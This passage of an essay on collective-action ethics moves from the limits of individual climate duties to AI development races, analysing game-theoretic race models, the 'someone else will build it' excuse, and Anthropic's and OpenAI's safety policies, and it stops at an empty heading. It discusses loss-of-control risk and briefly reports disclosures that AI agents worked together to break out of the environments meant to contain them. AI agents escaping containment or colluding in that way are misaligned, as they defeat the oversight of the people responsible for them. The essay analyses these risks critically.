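Everyone in this debate except strict utilitarians accepts some limit on sacrifice, but few agree on where it lies. Augustin Fragnière uses a distinction between "concentrated" and "spread" harm, along with "moral thresholds", to explain why one person's climate duties are not extremely demanding. In *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties*, Hickey (2021) replies that Fragnière's commitments are problematic and would not establish this conclusion even if we granted them. He thinks anyone who wants to show that the duty to cut emissions cannot demand too much will need another argument.

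Parfit's example of the torturers gives some reason to share Hickey's doubts. Few people think that spreading the pain across a thousand victims makes what each torturer does much better. Similarly, if the harm from emissions is a small addition to many people's losses, spreading it does not obviously reduce how much an emitter is morally required to sacrifice to avoid causing it.

Cripps suggests a provisional limit at "significant cost", meaning serious interference with a central human interest, even for a short time. On this view, nobody would have to break a leg for the climate, or spend weeks away from their young children. She admits that the limit might be much higher if the duty comes from a duty not to harm others, or if the emergency is more like a war. Baatz limits the duty to what people can do while still living a decent life. He would expect more of an unmarried person in a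 city than of a family in the countryside, because the family would find it harder to give up a car. Göran Duus-Otterström objects that a victim's interest in surviving seems weightier than an emitter's interest in living decently. Baatz replies that giving up a decent life to save somebody would be admirable, but that failing to do so is not always blameworthy.

These disputes matter much less for organising than for changing how one lives, because attending a few meetings threatens neither a decent life nor a central human interest. A herder who never raises the subject of a quota therefore cannot claim that doing so would be too demanding.

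### Five tests

Together these arguments suggest five tests of whether a party, such as a herder, a company or a government, has done its part in seeking an agreement.

1. It has said on what terms it would limit itself. The test comes from Hobbes's requirement that people be willing "when others are so too", and from Goodin's point that only genuine willingness excuses. Hobbes adds that nobody should claim a right that she would deny to the rest, so terms that exempt the speaker do not count. The terms should include a date. Maltais cites Chrisoula Andreou's puzzle that one more year of burning fossil fuels can always look worthwhile, even to people who want to stop, and a promise to cooperate "eventually" has the same weakness. Kant would reject the test, because he thinks that people in conflict owe one another a common authority and may not set conditions for joining it.

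2. It accepts checks. Hobbes holds that people who disagree must submit to an arbitrator, that nobody is fit to judge her own case, and that nobody should judge who stands to gain from one side's victory. A herder who offers to count her own cows has therefore offered very little. Some people would call the test unnecessary where neighbours trust each other, and Ostrom's experiments, in which groups kept agreements that nobody enforced, give them some support. Nor does it require a party to open its books while all its rivals keep theirs closed.

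3. It does not work against an agreement. This follows from Hobbes's "unfeigned" endeavour, and Johnson condemned companies that fight rules meant to bind all their competitors. Opposing a particular proposal is different. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity that Cripps mentions, supports action on the climate but opposes most tidal barrages and some wind farms because they damage wildlife. It passes if it backs other ways to cut emissions and fails if its objections would leave nothing standing. Gauthier would excuse a party that an agreement would leave worse off, such as the rancher with six cows.

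4. It holds back meanwhile, as far as this helps. Johnson came to accept limited restraint of this kind, and Cripps argues that personal cuts can encourage others and show a willingness to accept regulation. Maltais would reject the test where an agreement is unlikely, except for cuts that are hardly a burden. Placani and Baatz would reject it for the opposite reason, since they think that people should stop contributing to harm whether or not their restraint brings an agreement closer.

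5. It bears a real cost. Cripps takes this from a later argument by Lawford-Smith that a signal of willingness to accept regulation has to be costly before others will believe it. Maltais would reject the test, because a vote for a green party costs almost nothing, and Murphy would not let the cost rise above a fair share.

The fifth test is the weakest account of what anyone owes. A herder who could save the pasture with one friendly remark would have done her part without giving anything up. Cripps herself notes that other people are more likely to copy a green habit if it looks easy or enjoyable than if it looks like a sacrifice. The test is more useful for judging sincerity, because someone who wants the negotiations to fail can easily claim to support them. It therefore matters most when a party gains from the lack of rules and outsiders cannot tell what it intends.

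The rancher gains in this way. Suppose she offers to take all six of her cows off the pasture if each neighbour removes one. She lets the others count her herd, supports the quota at every meeting, and removes one cow at once to show that she means it, losing 0.8 by doing so. She passes all five tests, and if the neighbours still refuse, she has done her part in seeking an agreement. But each neighbour still loses 1 because of her five remaining cows, and on Placani's view she owes it to them to remove those she can live without.

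## Is a race between AI developers a tragedy of the commons?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, compete to be first with each new generation. Many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and do enormous harm. If developers raise that risk by moving fast and testing little, they are using up a condition that everyone shares, namely that no such system has escaped. States may be in their own race, since the United States and China could each want to be first to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

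### The pasture and the race

| | Herders on a pasture | Developers or states in a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | Ten, or millions where the commons is the atmosphere | A few companies, or two leading states |
| **Gain from doing more** | One more cow's milk | A better chance of coming first |
| **Who bears the harm** | The herders, in equal shares | The racers and everyone else |
| **Effect of one party** | Too small to ruin the commons | Perhaps enough to cause a disaster |
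| **Signs of danger** | Thinning grass | Forecasts and test results that experts dispute |

A race between AI developers is not a tragedy of the commons by Johnson's definition. He requires that no single user take enough to threaten the resource alone, whereas one developer's system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The broader definition may still fit, because each developer may do better by going faster whatever the others do, and all may end up worse off than if they had all gone slower. The size of each contribution also strengthens the case for restraint, because a company that trains one of the world's few leading models cannot argue, as a Sunday driver can about a gallon of petrol, that its contribution changes nothing.

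The prize makes it harder for a developer to hold back alone than it is for a herder. A herder who keeps her cow at home loses the benefit of one cow, but a developer that slows down may lose the whole prize, and it raises the chance that somebody less careful will win. The prize also makes it easier to hold back together, because if all the racers slow down equally, each keeps its place. The main loss is then that everyone waits longer for whatever good the technology does.

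*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. With illustrative figures, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead.

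The danger to the racers themselves gives them a selfish reason to be careful. A herder bears only a tenth of the damage her cow does, but a chief executive whose company causes a catastrophe may die in it. A race may therefore not be a prisoner's dilemma. But if the racers all thought the gamble worthwhile, they would have no motive to agree on limits, and billions of people who had no say would still run the risk.

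### More teams, less care

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Later writers have built on this simple model.

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
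3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

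With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent. The two-team case resembles the pasture, because each team has a reason to cut safety even though both end up worse off. If both took every precaution, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if its rival took every precaution, a team would do best by lowering its own safety to about 82 per cent, for a payoff of 0.54. When both choose one half, each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is only 0.25.

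Less hostility between teams greatly reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, while with five teams the risk falls to 60 per cent.

More information generally increases the risk. In the original case, with *µ* and *e* equal to 1, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. Barrett and Dannenberg found that people cooperated better when they knew where a threshold lay, but knowing how close a rival is can have the opposite effect. Inspectors who reveal each side's progress without enforcing any limit might therefore speed up a race.

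Whether developers in a race face a collective problem also depends on how likely a disaster is. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, cite an earlier result about short races between developers who copy successful strategies. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. Below 33 per cent, they do better if all are careless. Above 78 per cent, they become careful without regulation.

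The pasture has the same three ranges, and the tragedy occurs only in the middle one. But Cimpeanu and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses, so a 30 per cent risk that suits the developers might appal everyone else.

### When it pays a state to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint of May 2026 that has not been through peer review, allow for a disaster much worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses causes none. Four other quantities affect the result:

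- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far one state is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** 0 if a safe victory benefits both states equally, and 1 if the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of losing control (*C*):** how bad a catastrophe would be, where winning safely is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty (*σ*):** how little capability and speed determine who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so it behaves more like luck.

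Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays a small part (*σ* = 0.1). A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe, and a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe victory is good, each victory is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average. Racing against a rival that has paused is then worth 0.82 × 0.25, or about 0.20. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.50, so a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

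The same formulas give one state's payoffs for smaller and larger catastrophes:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, the rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses, the rival races** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 4, each does better by matching the other, so they face an assurance problem. At *C* = 10, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does, and they need no agreement. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The situation changes at *C* values of about 1.6 and 8.9. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If *W* is 0.7, for example, Preemption ends when *C* passes 0.8.

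The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does better by pausing even if the other state races. The other state races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

The trust that two evenly matched states need before pausing also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it would be twice as bad as a safe victory is good, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. If it would be four times as bad, the state need only be 31 per cent sure.

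Disagreement about the danger can undermine this. Suppose one state puts *C* at 4 and its equally capable rival puts it at 1. The rival races whatever the other state does, so the more worried state also does better by racing, with a payoff of −0.18 instead of −0.31. Herders who disagree about the grass can go and look at it, but states have no such check on a catastrophe that has not happened. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived danger is rising and cite expert statements, opinion polls and government summits. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how officials would weigh a loss of control against winning the race.

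The model may also overstate the value of pausing. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins later with no risk of catastrophe. A real pause would not guarantee that researchers learn to make superintelligence safe. If some risk remained after the pause, or if the prize never came, pausing would be worth less than 0.50, and the race would have to be more dangerous for pausing to be the better choice.

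### Four versions of one payoff table

Arguments that an arms race between states must be a prisoner's dilemma often depend on what they leave out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this conclusion by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that measure, anything that slows a state down makes it less secure. The formula has no term for what a state would lose if its own AI escaped control, so taking care can never increase the state's measured security.

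Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and revise it three times. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every intellectual task. These are one party's payoffs:

| | View of those who favour racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
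|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **It races alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **It holds back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haste lowers the value of a mutual race because it adds to several dangers at once, including loss of control, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. Technical work could at most remove the danger from AI with the wrong goals. The other dangers also require laws and treaties, which take time. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping.

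The second revision concerns what the winner gets. Supporters of racing expect the first state with AGI to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that gaining this advantage may require a very long lead, which rivals could shorten by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centres. The third revision raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation can reduce the dangers without increasing the risk of war. The result is a stag hunt, also called an assurance problem.

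Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the first revision does not change it: racing is still better whatever the rival does. Under the second, a party certain that its rival will hold back is indifferent, but any doubt makes racing better. The argument therefore depends on the third revision, which is the most questionable. Cooperation may well be worth 5 once states have an agreement that they can check, but supporters of racing doubt that states can get one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have relied on the risks alone. A state that races alone may also lose control of what it builds, and if that danger lowered its payoff from 4 to below 3, the states would already be in an assurance problem.

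### The case for racing

Someone can accept that mutual restraint would be best and still conclude that her country should race, if she expects the rival to race anyway. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two evenly matched states that both race run a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one pauses alone, the risk falls only to 12.3 per cent, because the other will probably win and is still taking the same risks. But the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent. If defeat means living permanently under a dictatorship, she may reasonably think that too much to give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe by less than three percentage points.

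Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in June 2024. He feared that a Chinese victory could make totalitarian rule permanent. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he also argued that a healthy American lead would improve safety, because the United States could use part of it to slow down and do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. If a victory for democracies would be much better for the whole world, racing might even be a duty to others and not merely an act of self-interest.

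*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a leader can use its lead to pause alone for a limited time. In an illustrative calculation, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan for the United States to win the race and use its lead to make AI safe. China might attack before the United States finished, an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and a government that had raced to win might not use its lead for safety. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who believe the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

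The slogan implies that defeat is at least as bad as extinction, which is hard to defend. People can outlive a dictatorship and sometimes overthrow it, and extinction would also kill everyone in countries that had no part in the race. But one can argue for racing without the slogan. A small added risk of extinction may be worth taking to avoid a large chance of lasting tyranny, just as people accept small risks of death for other important ends. This argument is strongest if the added risk is small and the rival's decision is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think no opponent is certain to race, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

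### What each game requires

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need enforcement, as the herders did. Companies in one country can get it from their government, and a developer's voluntary pledge alone would not solve the problem. States have no authority above them, so they must penalise one another. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a country that discovers the other cheating penalises it by restarting its own development.

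That threat works only while the other side has time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could reach the frontier in less time with each month that passes. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a duty to seek agreement includes paying for better ways to monitor one.

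If the race is an assurance problem, the parties need trust and verification more than punishment. One side's restraint is most useful when the other can see it, so they should choose limits that outsiders can check. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, points out that the 1963 nuclear test treaty banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance but not underground ones. The speed at which AI improves itself is hard to detect, like an underground test, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

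If one side would race regardless, an agreement with it may be impossible. A leader in the Subversion range should still pause, even on self-interest alone. A state that is level with its rival has a stronger excuse for racing. As with Goodin's neighbours and the fallen tree, that excuse holds only if the state would really have stopped had its rival been willing to. It should also keep offering to stop and try to change the rival's mind.

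Sinha argues that Subversion ends when the weaker state believes in the danger, not when it is short of chips. Sinha is right about what makes the weaker state stop. If that state puts *C* at 3, it still races when the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.5, but its chance of winning falls from 38 to 3 per cent. Export controls might therefore make its race less dangerous, even though they don't bring an agreement closer.

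### How to tell which game it is

Telling the two games apart requires knowing what each side would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. Each side's choice depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be and how much it expects to gain by winning. Sinha reports that President Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes this expects the largest possible gain from winning, and so has the least reason to pause. But politicians and companies may exaggerate the prize to win votes or avoid regulation.

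Governments' actions are better evidence. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that states were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues made a similar case in October 2026, noting that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, and that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. But the chief executive of China's Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

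This evidence suggests that neither government is racing as hard as it could, but not that either would hold back if it came to expect superintelligence soon. A government that thinks the prize is science fiction probably thinks the same of the danger. Three kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **How much time precautions take.** If careful developers are hardly slower than careless ones, the temptation to cut corners is small.
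- **How quickly followers catch up.** If a lead disappears within months, winning is probably worth less than those who favour racing suppose.
- **What a party does when it feels safe.** A leader that slows down when its rivals are far behind was probably racing out of fear. One that speeds up wants the prize itself.

An offer of a mutual pause with inspections on both sides would test more directly which problem the parties face. A state in an assurance problem has reason to accept, because inspections would let it confirm that its rival had paused too. A state in a prisoner's dilemma wants inspectors in its rival's data centres but not in its own. Refusal would not be conclusive, since a state may also fear that inspectors will steal its secrets, but a state with that fear could propose a less intrusive way to check.

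## Does "someone else will build it anyway" excuse a developer?

Companies that build AI models they think may be dangerous often argue that refusing would be pointless, because a rival would soon build something similar. This is the *replaceability argument*, that a harmful act is excusable if someone else would otherwise do it. Arms dealers have long used it too.

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover (1975) thought that most of us are reluctant to take this argument very seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences. For example, if another dealer would sell the same guns to the same army tomorrow, refusing to sell them today saves nobody.

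Glover distinguished this argument from other claims that an act makes no difference. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists one of his examples, the Baked Bean Bandits, among its key points. A hundred bandits each used to steal one villager's lunch. Now each takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. The villagers go just as hungry, but none would miss the one bean any bandit took. The bandits' excuse is that each theft is too small to matter. The arms dealer admits that his guns will kill people, but says that refusing to sell them would save no one because someone else would supply them. A frontier developer can hardly use the bandits' excuse, because its model might cause a catastrophe by itself, so the developer has to use the arms dealer's.

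### Five developers

In an invented example, five developers are each training a powerful model, and each model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. One developer wonders whether to stop.

| | Risk from each developer | Total risk |
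|---|---|---|
| **All five carry on** | 2% | 9.6% |
| **One leaves, the other four carry on** | 2% | 7.8% |
| **One leaves, the other four hurry** | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| **One halves its risk, the other four carry on** | 1% for one, 2% for the rest | 8.7% |
| **All five agree to halve their risk** | 1% | 4.9% |

If the other four developers carry on as before, leaving removes almost 2 percentage points of risk, and the excuse fails. It holds only if the four speed up until each adds 2.5 per cent, perhaps because they take over the departing developer's customers, researchers and computing power. If they reached only 2.25 per cent each, the total risk would be 8.7 per cent, and leaving would still remove about half of the risk that the fifth developer had added.

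The excuse also depends on how soon someone else would build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety work. He is defending a coordinated slowdown, but if time is that valuable, a shorter delay should be worth something too. A leading developer that stopped might delay a dangerous model by months, whereas one motorist who stays at home delays a climate tipping point by millionths of a second. The excuse therefore works only if someone else would build the model about as soon and make it about as dangerous.

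Even a developer that meets this requirement has shown only that leaving would achieve nothing. It could stay and halve its own risk, which would lower the total to 8.7 per cent if no other developer did the same. It could also seek an agreement to bring the total down to 4.9 per cent, lower than any of the five could achieve alone.

### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes the stronger claim that the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders than without one. Amodei thinks rushing the technology is reckless, but he also thinks that a company that refused to build it would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He describes a middle way, a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete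 on safety.

In a second essay on pacing, Amodei gives an example of how this works. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of what recruits care about.

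The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, credits the first with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an independent research centre, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also asking for such documents, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

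It is also much easier for rivals to copy a written safety policy than to join a pause in development. This may explain how Anthropic can believe both that rivals follow its example on safety policies and that they would not stop if it did. But the more influence Anthropic claims for its example, the harder it is to assume that its restraint would have none.

Being more careful than one's rivals is not enough to make the stronger claim true. Suppose the fifth developer in the invented example adds only a 1 per cent risk, half as much as each of the others. The total risk is 8.7 per cent with it and 7.8 per cent without it, so it still makes the world more dangerous unless its presence changes what others do. It might keep out a less careful company that would have brought the total to 9.6 per cent. Or it might make its rivals safer, but it would have to cut each one's risk from 2 to about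 1.75 per cent just to offset its own.

A careful developer may also make its competitors more dangerous. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that this induces other companies to join both races. He considers this a bad trade, since he thinks even Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". If competition from a careful fifth developer raised the risk from each of the others from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the total would be 10.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent without it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, teams also generally take fewer precautions when they have more competitors.

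Nobody has measured which influence is larger. Mowshowitz adds that a company can lead on safety from second place, and says Amodei admits this. Anthropic could reply that a company has to work on the most capable models to study their dangers, and that researchers and customers would lose interest in a company that fell far behind. These are good reasons to stay near the front, but much weaker reasons to be first to reach each new level of capability.

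### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have written forms of the replaceability argument into their policies. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

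The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* applies the same reasoning to a pause. One laboratory could pause immediately, it says, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company was in front. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees that one laboratory's pause would accomplish little.

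Anthropic still plans to keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including protections against people who want its help to make chemical or biological weapons. But its commitments to delay depend on its competitors. The appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers three situations, and the first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row of this table is a case that the appendix leaves out:

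| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| **It has a significant lead with a highly capable model** | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has the lead |
| **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures** | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| **A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match as cheaply** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
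| **It is level with careless competitors** | None |

The missing case is the one in which a race is most dangerous and a developer would lose the most by pausing alone. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and under its current policy it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open. The commitments also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether they apply.

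These are the commitments of a conditional cooperator. They could work well in an assurance problem if developers could check one another's safeguards. Without such checks, five developers could all adopt the same policy, wait for strong evidence about the others, and carry on without breaking their word. Anthropic acknowledges the need for checks in its June essay, where it says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same.

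Anthropic also defends its new policy on grounds that do not depend on whether someone else would build the model anyway. It says some of the safeguards it once had in mind may be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation that Anthropic cites, judges that securing a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good excuse for lacking the safeguard but a poor one for building a model that needs it, because a company that cannot secure a model can still decide not to train it.

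OpenAI, by contrast, applies its safeguards by default but may relax them. When it published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics objected to the clause at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported.

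The condition about overall risk matters most. Suppose one of the five developers becomes careless and adds 4 per cent while the other four still add 2 per cent each, for a total risk of 11.5 per cent. If each of the four relaxed to 3.9 per cent, they would all still be more careful than the rival, but the total would rise to 18.1 per cent. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, provided OpenAI counts how other companies will respond to its own adjustment. If each company counted only its own latest small step, together the steps could still add up to a large increase.

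In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may change. OpenAI has also shown that a developer can pause without waiting for its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

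Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company for saying so openly, since that is better than quietly breaking a promise later. That is fair, but outsiders had relied on the old commitment as a point at which one leading company would stop. Amodei still promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice when that happens.

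### Not worse, but still wrong?

A man steals an unlocked bicycle that another thief would have taken ten minutes later. The owner is no worse off as a result, but the man still has to give the bicycle back, and the other thief does not excuse him. The argument that "someone else will build it anyway" shows at most that building it leaves the world no worse than it would have been, which makes building it right only if nothing else matters.

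Glover's essay discusses one reason to reject that assumption. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument about integrity under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle". The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a person can refuse to let a lie come into the world through him, even if it comes anyway. Williams's best-known example is George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that a theory that simply tells George to compare the results and accept misses something about his relation to his own actions.

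Many people would think that George may refuse the job, but it is harder to say that he must. If his slow work prevented an epidemic, the people he saved would have little reason to share his scruples. His case also differs from Anthropic's. George makes the world safer by working less zealously than his replacement would, whereas Anthropic works on safety while also helping to lead the technology's development. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. The company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but it is plainly not slowing the work down as George would.

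Researchers inside the companies also face George's choice. If one resigns, the company can hire somebody else, so by the replaceability argument her resignation changes little. But Glover also considered what he called "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference has an effect by influencing other people. What a researcher says in public after leaving could have this kind of effect, and the company would find that harder to undo than her work is to replace.

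In September 2026, Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. This followed employee resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of the environments meant to contain them. The resignations may have contributed to Altman's change of approach, but the security failures might have been enough without them. Amodei's account of recruitment gives some reason to think the resignations mattered, because if companies change their practices when candidates explain why they chose a competitor, they should also notice when researchers explain why they left.

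### When everyone has the same excuse

All five developers in the invented example can use the replaceability argument. If the other four would always hurry to fill the gap, each can truthfully say that the total would stay at 9.6 per cent if it left. Yet together they could bring the total down to 4.9 per cent. The argument therefore excuses a developer for failing to leave, but not for failing to help the five agree. A developer that relies on it should want an agreement, since its defence is that the others will not stop. Like Goodin's neighbours, it has an excuse only if it would have stopped had the others been willing to.

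Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. If the company decides that the industry's overall risk is high, but justifies going ahead partly because rivals would pose similar risks anyway (a "marginal risk analysis"), it must report what it did to make the public aware of the danger and to encourage regulation. This requirement rightly ties the replaceability argument to the duty to seek agreement, but it demands only a report and does not specify how much advocacy would be enough.

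OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same problem. In June 2026 it said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules. This is a good argument against letting one company set the pace for everyone. It does not show that a company should continue at full speed until governments act, because doing so also helps to set the pace.

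The stronger claim, that a careful developer makes the world safer by taking part, is harder for every developer to make at once. If each of the five developers believes it is the most careful, at least four are mistaken, and all five may be racing to keep a dangerous technology from one another. Likewise, an American company may fear that authoritarian powers will lead in AI if it stops, while a Chinese company may have a similar fear about American power.

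### Who decides which developer is careful?

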